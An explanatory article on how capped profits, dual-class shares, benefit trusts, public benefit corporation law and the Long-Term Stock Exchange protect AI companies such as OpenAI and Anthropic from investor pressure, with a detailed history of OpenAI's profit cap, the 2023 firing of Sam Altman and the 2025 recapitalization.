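# Capped profits, dual-class shares, benefit trusts and the Long-Term Stock Exchange as protection for AI companies against investor pressure

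## How investors press a company, and what can shield it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence need enormous sums for compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run their models). Most of that money comes from investors who expect a return. Several of these companies have also promised to weigh safety, or the good of humanity, against profit, and their founders have worried that investors would push the companies to break that promise. Some founders have also wanted to stay in charge. Both motives have led to unusual legal structures, including caps on what investors may earn, shares with extra votes, and trusts that choose directors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have built the most elaborate ones. Google, Meta and SpaceX rely on a much older device, shares that give their founders extra votes.

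### Cash and control

An ordinary share gives its holder cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights are a claim on the company's profits and on the proceeds of a sale. Control rights are the power to elect directors and to vote on or block major decisions. In the simplest kind of company, an investor with a tenth of the stock receives a tenth of the dividends and casts a tenth of the votes.

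Lawyers can separate a share's vote from its claim on profits. A nonvoting share carries a claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. Anthropic's trust holds the opposite kind of stock, which *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) described as a single share that lets five trustees vote as a unit but that they can neither sell nor profit from.

Control matters mostly because of the board of directors, which oversees the company and hires its chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's own account of its design, explains how directors ordinarily answer to stockholders. Stockholders elect and remove directors and can sue them for breach of duty, and directors are often paid partly in stock. Customers, workers and the public have no right to elect, remove or sue directors. The board of a company with an ordinary structure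 therefore has strong reasons to put stockholders first.

### The channels of pressure

Investors press a company most visibly through votes and board seats. Venture capital firms, which buy into young companies, often get a board seat along with their stock. They invest in many companies, hoping that one or two will be huge successes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that this gives them a reason to encourage high-risk strategies. Once a company's shares trade publicly, an activist investor can buy a stake and campaign for different directors or a different strategy.

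Investors without a majority can get much of the same power by contract. They may ask for a veto over new shares, new debt or a merger. Loan agreements often include covenants, which are promises by the company, such as keeping a minimum amount of cash in the bank. If the company breaks one, the lender can usually demand early repayment.

*Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), a Delaware court opinion, gives a clear example of investor pressure. The facts here are the suing stockholders' allegations, which the judge had to accept at that stage of the case. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, had to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and had failed to raise new equity. Two investment funds already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its common stock. On January 20 they offered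 $15 million. On January 30, the day before the deadline, they offered $20 million with an option to convert the old debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price later raised to $2.25. A financing round in 2021 had valued the stock at $15.50 a share.

Conversion would raise the funds' stake in the company to nearly 85%. Stockholders who together owned more than half the company wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote, but they never got one. A committee of three disinterested directors approved the deal in March, and the funds gained the right to name seven directors and to veto new stock, new debt, mergers, and the hiring and firing of managers.

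The holders of most of the votes lost that dispute. MPower needed cash by a fixed date and the two funds had it. A founder with extra votes would have faced the same deadline. People who study AI companies worry most about this kind of pressure, in which investors refuse to supply the next round of money. Startups raise money in stages, and *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites work by the legal scholar Gad Weiss on how venture investors can use those stages to push safety down a company's list of priorities. Investors don't have to make threats, because a board that must raise money again in a year will think about what the next buyers want.

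Suppliers can exert the same kind of pressure. Much of Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of cloud computing credits, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that the company's work would almost stop if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

A falling share price presses a company less directly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales and applies it to AI. Hart and Zingales imagine a company that forgoes some profit in order to behave well. A bidder offers shareholders a premium, planning to drop the good behavior and make back more than the premium. Small shareholders may prefer the company as it is, but each knows that one decision to sell will hardly change the outcome, so they feel no responsibility for it and sell. Directors who expect this abandon the good behavior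 themselves, so that a bidder has nothing to gain from ending it. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift" and expect it even where no bidder is in sight, because directors tend to believe that the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value.

Investors can apply this kind of pressure only if the company's shares trade publicly or there is at least a plausible buyer. They became fully able to do so at Anthropic on November 19, 2026, when its shares began trading. Critics cited in McQue (2026), *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, expect the listing to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

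Employees who hold stock can also press a company, though they are not investors in the usual sense. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. By Fried and Reiter's count, 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. The employees had a lot of money at stake. Outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employee shares, and some were considering writing the equity down to zero. A sale that went through in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

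*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for people and firms that hold a large stake in a company's future profits and also provide something it cannot do without. It concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded themselves against shareholders when staff and computing suppliers were the greater danger. The chapter acknowledges that it is speculating about motives, and a revolt out of loyalty to Altman, or out of anger at a badly explained firing, would have looked much the same from outside. But OpenAI's board lost even though it had the formal power to fire him and no shareholder could vote it out.

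### Four tools

A capped-profit company limits investors' cash-flow rights to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the rest goes to a nonprofit. OpenAI's early investors accepted a cap of up to a hundred times their investment. A cap doesn't change voting or contractual rights, but once investors reach it, they gain nothing from further profit and have no financial reason to press for it. Below the cap, they want profit as much as any other shareholder would.

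Dual-class shares give some holders more votes than others, often ten to one. If a founder owns 10% of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder casts 100 of every 190 votes, or just under 53%. Other investors can then no longer use votes or board seats to press the company. They can also apply less pressure through the share price, since no bidder can take over the company without the founder's consent. Lenders, suppliers and staff keep all the leverage they had. Some companies add a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes on a set date or after an event such as the founder's departure.

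A benefit trust gives people with no financial stake the power to elect directors. The leading example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees pick their own successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. Fried and Reiter call such people mission guardians, who can overrule investors for the sake of the company's stated purpose. Like supervoting shares, a trust stops investors from using director elections to press the company, but it gives the votes to someone other than the founder. A trust has no capital to offer, so it cannot replace an investor who leaves.

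The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, tries to reduce pressure from the share price. It requires companies that list there to adopt and publish long-term policies, in the hope of attracting shareholders who will keep their shares through a bad quarter. Its early plans also included tenure voting, which gives a share more votes the longer its owner holds it. This would weaken activists, who have usually bought their shares recently. Neither idea addresses the pressure investors can apply through contract terms or a company's need for its next round of funding.

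### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, which governs both, defines a PBC as a for-profit company that must name at least one specific public benefit in its founding certificate. Its directors must balance that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement of its objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and its results. The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it.

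Only stockholders may sue to enforce the balancing duty, as Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022) notes. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so the public can't sue even if the stated benefit is the good of humanity. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a company worth $100 billion, they would need $2 billion of stock if it is private but only $2 million if it is listed. Going public therefore makes it far easier for a small shareholder who cares about the mission to sue.

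Investors who sue the directors may find it hard to win, because the law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested, and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director an interested party.

Some scholars consider the PBC form nearly redundant, because courts already defer to the directors of ordinary corporations on most business decisions. A sale of control is the exception, because directors who sell an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for stockholders under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. Even if its directors thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, rejecting his offer would have breached their duties, because the offer was so far above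 the company's estimated worth. The directors of a PBC could have considered the effect on the forum as well as the price.

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) explains that no Delaware court had ruled directly on those duties until July 29, 2026. The ruling came in the MPower case, because MPower is itself a PBC. Cook held that a PBC's directors need not aim only at the highest price, and he dismissed the stockholders' suit. The stockholders had complained that the committee did too little to find a better offer, which concerned just one of the interests that directors must balance. The decision confirmed that a PBC's board may refuse the highest bidder, but it also protected a board that had let two funds take most of the company. Nobody in the case alleged that the deal hurt MPower's mission,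 and it may not have. But directors whom investors put on a PBC's board have this freedom too.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status does not take power from shareholders, who still elect the directors. It does give directors more freedom between elections, and Ortutay reports that shareholders tend to dislike it for that. Anthropic cited a similar limit as its reason for adding a trust: PBC status permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it.

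A company can also drop its public benefit corporation (PBC) status. Delaware's PBC statute requires no special vote to leave, and in 2020 the state lowered the vote an existing corporation needs to become a PBC, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's advisory *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022). Musk's AI company xAI, a PBC under Nevada law, quietly gave up the status, and his own lawyer was still calling it a PBC a year later, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

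### What to ask of each case

The same questions apply to an ice cream maker and a rocket company: who pressed the company and through which channel, how the structure worked under that pressure, what changed afterwards, and whether the structure protected the mission or the people in control.

A structure that protects a founder's control also protects the company's mission as long as the founder believes in it. It may stop protecting the mission if the founder dies, has a change of heart, or finds the mission too expensive. Founders with supervoting shares have as much power to abandon the mission as they had to defend it.

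A structure is unproven until someone challenges it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly." Many of these arrangements have yet to reach that point in public. Ben & Jerry's had an independent board with power to overrule its parent company, Unilever. The board settled its disputes privately for about two decades before an open fight in 2021, so someone judging it in 2020 would probably have called it a success.

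If a company has had no publicly known disputes with investors, its structure may have deterred them, profit and mission may not yet have conflicted, or the people meant to protect the mission may have given way in private. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that actual power inside an AI company may not match what is on paper, so the documents alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Better evidence would be a known dispute in which an investor had the means to press a demand but failed because of the structure.

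## OpenAI's cap on investor returns, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, wanted to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match or surpass people at most mental work, and they wanted someone other than Google to do it. Musk gave about $38 million, but by 2017 the founders worried that AGI would take far more money than donors would give. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, while the others leaned toward a for-profit affiliate. He left the board in February 2018.

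This history comes from *Musk v. Altman* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026), a federal court order in Musk's later suit accusing his former colleagues of turning a charity into a business. OpenAI did need capital, but that may not have been the only motive. The judge quoted Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In May 2026 the jury dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late, CBS News reported. The trial therefore never settled whether the founders had done wrong, but it made public many of the terms that OpenAI had kept private.

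As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to sell and could not offer investors a return. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that could. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising money and serving its mission. The nonprofit became the general partner, which runs the business, while investors and employees became limited partners with a claim on profits. All the staff and substantially all the intellectual property moved to the partnership.

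OpenAI added several safeguards. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including any decision to pay investors. All investors and employees signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. OpenAI also warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation," in a passage that Fried and Reiter reproduce.

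### How the cap worked

Each investor's payout followed a simple rule:

payout = the smaller of (the investor's share of profits) and (cap × investment)

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $400 million, the cap would make no difference. If it came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. The University of Michigan invested $20 million on these terms, with a target payout of $2 billion, according to trial exhibits described in The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*.

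The AI researcher Irpan (2020) pointed out in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that a hundredfold return is roughly what an early investor in a very successful startup might make. First-round investors, whose returns were capped at that level, therefore gave up only the gains beyond it. OpenAI said it expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

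The same multiple constrains later investors less if they buy in at a higher valuation. In October 2024 a funding round valued OpenAI at $157 billion, as Fortune (2024) reported. An investor who entered at that price with a 100-times cap would reach it only when the company was worth about $15.7 trillion, or more if new shares diluted the stake. With a six-times cap, the investor would reach the limit at $942 billion. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion by May 2026, so within two years the six-times cap would have been close to taking effect, while the 100-times cap would have remained almost irrelevant.

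A cap therefore limits late investors only if its multiple is low. OpenAI recognized this in 2019, when it said it expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress. But it promised no schedule or formula, and negotiated each investor's cap separately. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that compiles the public evidence, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now."

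### Microsoft's terms

Altman's remark fits the terms that the court order lists for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The multiple that capped Microsoft's returns fell sharply after the first deal.

| Date | Invested | Most Microsoft could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

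The three caps add up to $92 billion on $13 billion invested. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the company's board the same figure in a January 2023 memo, which Musk's lawyer presented at trial, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the return could just as easily have been zero.

The deal also set the order of payment. Documents obtained by Fortune (2023) show that some early partners would get their principal back first. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment. After that, according to a Semafor report cited in another Fortune article (2023), Microsoft would receive 49%, other investors 49% and the nonprofit 2%. Once the investors reached their caps, all remaining profits would go to the nonprofit.

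On those terms, OpenAI would have had to distribute about $17 billion for Microsoft to recover its $13 billion, and roughly $161 billion more for Microsoft to reach its $92 billion ceiling. When it negotiated the deal, OpenAI expected a loss of more than $500 million for 2022 and projected revenue of $1 billion for 2024. Microsoft was so far below its ceiling that the cap gave it no reason to care less about profit.

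David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that Microsoft, other investors and the nonprofit together had fixed claims of $275 billion under the 2023 agreement. The nonprofit's share was $6.08 billion, based on a $60.8 million valuation of the intellectual property it had contributed. Schizer objected that the nonprofit would receive only about 2.2% of the total, while Microsoft would receive about 15 times as much (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

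Schizer's percentage leaves out the residual, the profits above the ceilings, which the cap was meant to reserve for the nonprofit. If OpenAI had distributed $275 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $6 billion. If it had distributed $1 trillion with the ceilings unchanged, the nonprofit would have received about $731 billion. The cap was therefore a generous promise to the public only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies ever. Even a great success short of that would have brought the nonprofit very little.

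The annual increase in the cap weakened the promise further. The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) relayed an early report of the increase, and the court order confirms it for Microsoft's third investment. At 20% a year, the cap would double in just under four years. After ten increases, the $60 billion cap would have reached about $370 billion, or 37 times Microsoft's investment. Investors have a fair reason to want such a term, because a fixed sum is worth less the later it arrives. But every dollar added to the cap came out of the residual, and the longer OpenAI took to become profitable, the less the cap would have limited investors' returns.

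No investor had earned enough from profits to reach its cap when OpenAI replaced capped interests with ordinary stock in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this change.

### A claim on profits without a vote

OpenAI's investors had almost none of the usual control rights. They had no vote on management decisions (Fortune, 2025), and the nonprofit's directors ran the business and chose their own successors.

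When competition regulators began asking about the partnership, Microsoft argued that it did not own any part of OpenAI and only had a right to capped profits, according to Semafor. But notes from a Microsoft meeting in October 2020, quoted in the court order, include the phrase "we are effectively owning," which the judge took to refer to OpenAI.

Contracts gave Microsoft much of the influence that it lacked as a voter. In 2019 it became the exclusive cloud computing supplier to both the nonprofit and the partnership. It also got an exclusive one-year license to commercialize one OpenAI model, which OpenAI could not release as open source during that year. The 2021 and 2023 deals widened Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft could therefore earn uncapped profits from products built on that technology, in addition to its capped share of OpenAI's profits.

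Some people at OpenAI already saw the nonprofit's control as a problem. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one stated aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control." The stated reason was "private benefit risk," the danger that a charity's assets would improperly enrich insiders. OpenAI did not make the change at the time, and the nonprofit still had full control when its directors decided to use it.

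### The board fires Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors. Altman and Brockman ran the company, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. The directors owed investors no duty that could outweigh the mission. Fortune (2023) reviewed investment materials and found nothing like a "key man" clause, which gives investors certain rights if a named executive leaves.

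At noon on Friday, November 17, the board told Altman in a video call that it was removing him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman, whom the board had left out of the call, resigned in protest. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Distrust and worries about how fast he was selling products apparently both played a part. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

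Microsoft learned of the board's decision to remove Altman minutes before the public did. It declared its support for the new leadership, then privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, and other investors also pressed for his return. None of these investors could remove a director. When Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the board that its duty could not be to let the company die, one director answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission." The director was probably right about the board's legal position.

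On Sunday the board still refused to give way. It replaced its interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues to lead a new research team. Nadella's lawyers had begun on Saturday to draw up papers for a new company.

On Monday, staff threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, and both Murati and Sutskever signed it. The employees' equity gave them a reason to want Altman back, but it also gave them a reason not to carry out the threat, because a mass departure would have wrecked the company whose shares they held. Microsoft's offer made the threat much more credible. All of them had signed the agreement putting the charter ahead of their own stakes, but it could not oblige anyone to keep working for a board they opposed.

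On November 22 the board agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo would leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman returned to the board the following March.

### Who beat the board

Many people concluded that investors had overridden the nonprofit, and the testimony in Musk's suit supports that conclusion. Toner told the court that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said the offer made the employees' threats far more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

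Nadella also influenced the choice of new directors, although Microsoft had no right to elect the board that would oversee its investment. He objected to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. He said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. He testified that he proposed mostly business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety."

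The other reading is that the board had a lawful power and used it badly. It gave Microsoft, its largest investor and main computing supplier, almost no warning. Its public explanation was vague, and Nadella, who said he could not get a straight answer in private either, dismissed the episode as "amateur city." Nadella had an obvious interest in blaming the board, but the directors' own allies also withdrew their support. Sutskever publicly regretted his part within three days, and the executive the board had picked to replace Altman joined the revolt against it.

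Fried and Reiter take this criticism further and compare the episode to the 2021 fight at Ben & Jerry's. They argue that the directors endangered investors and damaged their own mission. Altman stayed, while several of the more safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to people with money at risk would have caused such a crisis. That may be true, but such directors would also have been much less likely to dismiss a successful chief executive over safety, the kind of decision the nonprofit's control was meant to allow. It is also unclear how many of the departures resulted from the firing and how many from Altman's victory.

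The two readings are compatible. Microsoft's offer was powerful because so many employees were ready to leave, and the board had given them little reason to stay. If the directors had explained their decision more fully and chosen a successor the staff trusted, they might have kept enough employees to survive, though they would still have depended on Microsoft's computers.

The directors could also have held out and let the company collapse, which one of them had suggested might be consistent with the mission. But Microsoft had licenses to OpenAI's technology, the computers to develop it further, and an open job offer to the people who had built it. If the staff had left, they could have continued much the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over it.

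## How OpenAI's cap was removed, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI kept its legal structure after Altman's return, so the nonprofit still ran the business and investors still had capped returns and no vote. Over the next two years, investors got the cap removed by making new funding conditional on a restructuring.

### Money with a deadline

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. The investors could reportedly turn that money into debt if OpenAI did not restructure, and Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* gives the deadline as two years. As lenders, they could have demanded interest and repayment on fixed dates, which shareholders cannot do. OpenAI was spending more than it earned, so it would have had to raise money from others to repay them.

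SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set a tighter deadline. In March 2025 it committed $30 billion and gave OpenAI until the end of that year to restructure. If OpenAI failed, SoftBank could cut its contribution to $20 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* (2025). Sherwood News put the amount OpenAI risked losing higher, at $20 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that SoftBank approved $22.5 billion a few days before the deal closed, on condition that it did close. The accounts may differ because the $10 billion cut is what SoftBank could have withheld permanently, while the $22.5 billion is the payment it was withholding until the restructuring was complete.

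The nonprofit's directors could lawfully have refused these terms, but they would then have needed billions from other investors, who would probably have wanted the same terms. At these prices, a cap set at a low multiple had begun to limit what new investors could hope to earn.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit's directors would lose the power to fire the chief executive, which their predecessors had used against Altman.

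Press reports in January 2025 valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts that at between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. The statement is from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several advocates from AI safety groups.

OpenAI could not carry out the plan on its own, because a charity must use its assets for its purpose and state officials enforce that requirement. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." The law on public benefit corporations gives the public no such representative. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired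 the investment bank Moelis & Company to advise on the finances. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in his state, ran his own investigation.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI changed the plan to keep the nonprofit in control of the new corporation, but it still intended to remove the caps. Jennings's office credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, whom outside critics had been pressing to act.

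OpenAI's managers may have wanted the nonprofit in charge partly for their own protection. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain cites that report as a warning. If the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power to choose the company's board protects its managers from large shareholders but does little for the mission.

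Investors accepted the compromise. The revised plan allowed OpenAI to keep tens of billions of dollars in conditional funding, and SoftBank went ahead even though the nonprofit would still choose the board. Investors apparently cared more about the profit cap than about who appointed the directors. They may also have thought another board revolt unlikely. Almost all the directors from 2023 had left, and Axios described the board as now "much more tightly under [Altman's] control."

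### The recapitalization of October 28, 2025

OpenAI's recapitalization exchanged capped interests for ordinary stock in OpenAI Group PBC, a new public benefit corporation valued at $500 billion. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

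OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft negotiated good terms. Its new stake had no cap and was worth more than its three original caps, which totaled $92 billion. The comparison is rough, because a share price can fall and Microsoft's largest cap was rising by 20% a year.

Fortune reported that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any model that an independent panel verifies as AGI. OpenAI had earlier excluded AGI from Microsoft's license and reserved it for the nonprofit to govern. In return for the access, Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

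### What the Foundation kept

The Foundation controls the company through its Class N common stock. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the holder of this stock alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its material assets, or create most new kinds of stock that vote on directors.

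OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance competing interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

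The attorneys general also secured a continuing role. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, or any material cut in the rights of the Class N stock. The notice gives a state time to go to court but doesn't let it veto the change.

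Two provisions weaken the arrangement. The memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up the Class N stock, so the arrangement depends on those directors wanting to keep it. Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The shareholders' power to remove directors was weak at first. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, holders of about 90% of the other stock would have to vote for it. Microsoft could block the removal by siding with the Foundation. Even if the removal succeeded, the Foundation would appoint the replacement. The shareholders' power grows as the Foundation's percentage of the stock shrinks.

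### A residual exchanged for a percentage

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit had a claim on about 2% of profits plus everything left after investors reached their caps. Afterward, it had 26% of the stock and no claim on the leftover profits. Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays its owners.

The table compares the two claims using Schizer's figure of $275 billion in fixed claims, including about $6 billion for the nonprofit. Another column raises the total to $1 trillion, because Microsoft's largest cap was growing and later investors would have added their own caps. The last column ignores any dilution of the Foundation's stake.

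| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's old claim, ceilings of $275 billion | Nonprofit's old claim, ceilings of $1 trillion | 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $6 billion at most | $6 billion at most | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $6 billion at most | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit's old claim is worth more than its new one once total payouts pass about $363 billion with ceilings of $275 billion, or about $1.34 trillion with ceilings of $1 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gains from the change if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and loses heavily if it becomes one of the most profitable companies ever. If total payouts reached $5 trillion, the change would move between $2.7 trillion and $3.4 trillion from the nonprofit to investors and staff.

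A warrant, a right to receive more stock later, may return some of this to the Foundation. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. OpenAI calls the extra stock "significant" but has not said how much there would be.

One clear advantage of the new stake is that the Foundation could sell shares now to pay for grants, whereas the old residual would have paid nothing until investors had received hundreds of billions of dollars. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to work on disease and on protecting society from AI's risks, and in March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

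### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the harshest financial criticism. He argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in the company and was giving most of them away.

That could be true even though the nonprofit's stated share rose from 2% to 26%. If OpenAI had a one-in-ten chance of paying out $5 trillion and would otherwise pay out $100 billion, the average payout would be $590 billion, close to investors' valuation of the company. With ceilings of $275 billion, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth about $475 billion on average, and its new stake about $153 billion. If instead OpenAI were certain to pay out $500 billion and the ceilings had reached $1 trillion, the old claim would have been worth at most $6 billion, and the new stake $130 billion.

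So the charge of theft depends on how likely an enormous success was and how high the caps had risen. OpenAI has published neither the final caps nor the warrant's terms, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. Not For Private Gain therefore said it would be pleased if the stake and warrant matched the expected value of the old claim, but otherwise considered the deal a loss for the public. The California attorney general, relying on information from OpenAI, agreed not to object, on the basis that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

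Other critics doubted the Foundation's control. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory," because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board tried to do that when it fired Altman, though its failure rather supports his point. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed to the two boards, which were almost identical when the deal closed. Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so almost everyone who was supposed to overrule the company for the sake of the mission also helped run it.

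Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The California memorandum tries to deal with this by requiring annual training on directors' separate duties, but training cannot change their colleagues or incentives.

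The law professor Jesse Fried has nearly the opposite worry. He told *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026) that the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023, since investors still cannot easily remove them. He does not expect the present directors to do "anything crazy," but thinks a governance structure has to work for decades, under successors who are not yet known. Fried and Weissman can both be right, because a board that investors can't remove may defer to the chief executive for years and then become unpredictable when its members change.

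OpenAI's reply came mostly from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) argued that the nonprofit remains in control and now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." As the company grows, the Foundation's stake gains value, which provides more money for charitable work. He also said that the talks with the attorneys general had led to several changes that improved OpenAI.

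That reply is strongest on timing. If AI transforms the economy within a few years, money that a charity can spend before then may do more good than a larger sum later. But the reply does not address the conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution, and the 26% stake gives it the same reason. The old residual had this flaw too, since it paid well only if OpenAI made enormous profits.

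### Musk's suit and the record of the safety committee

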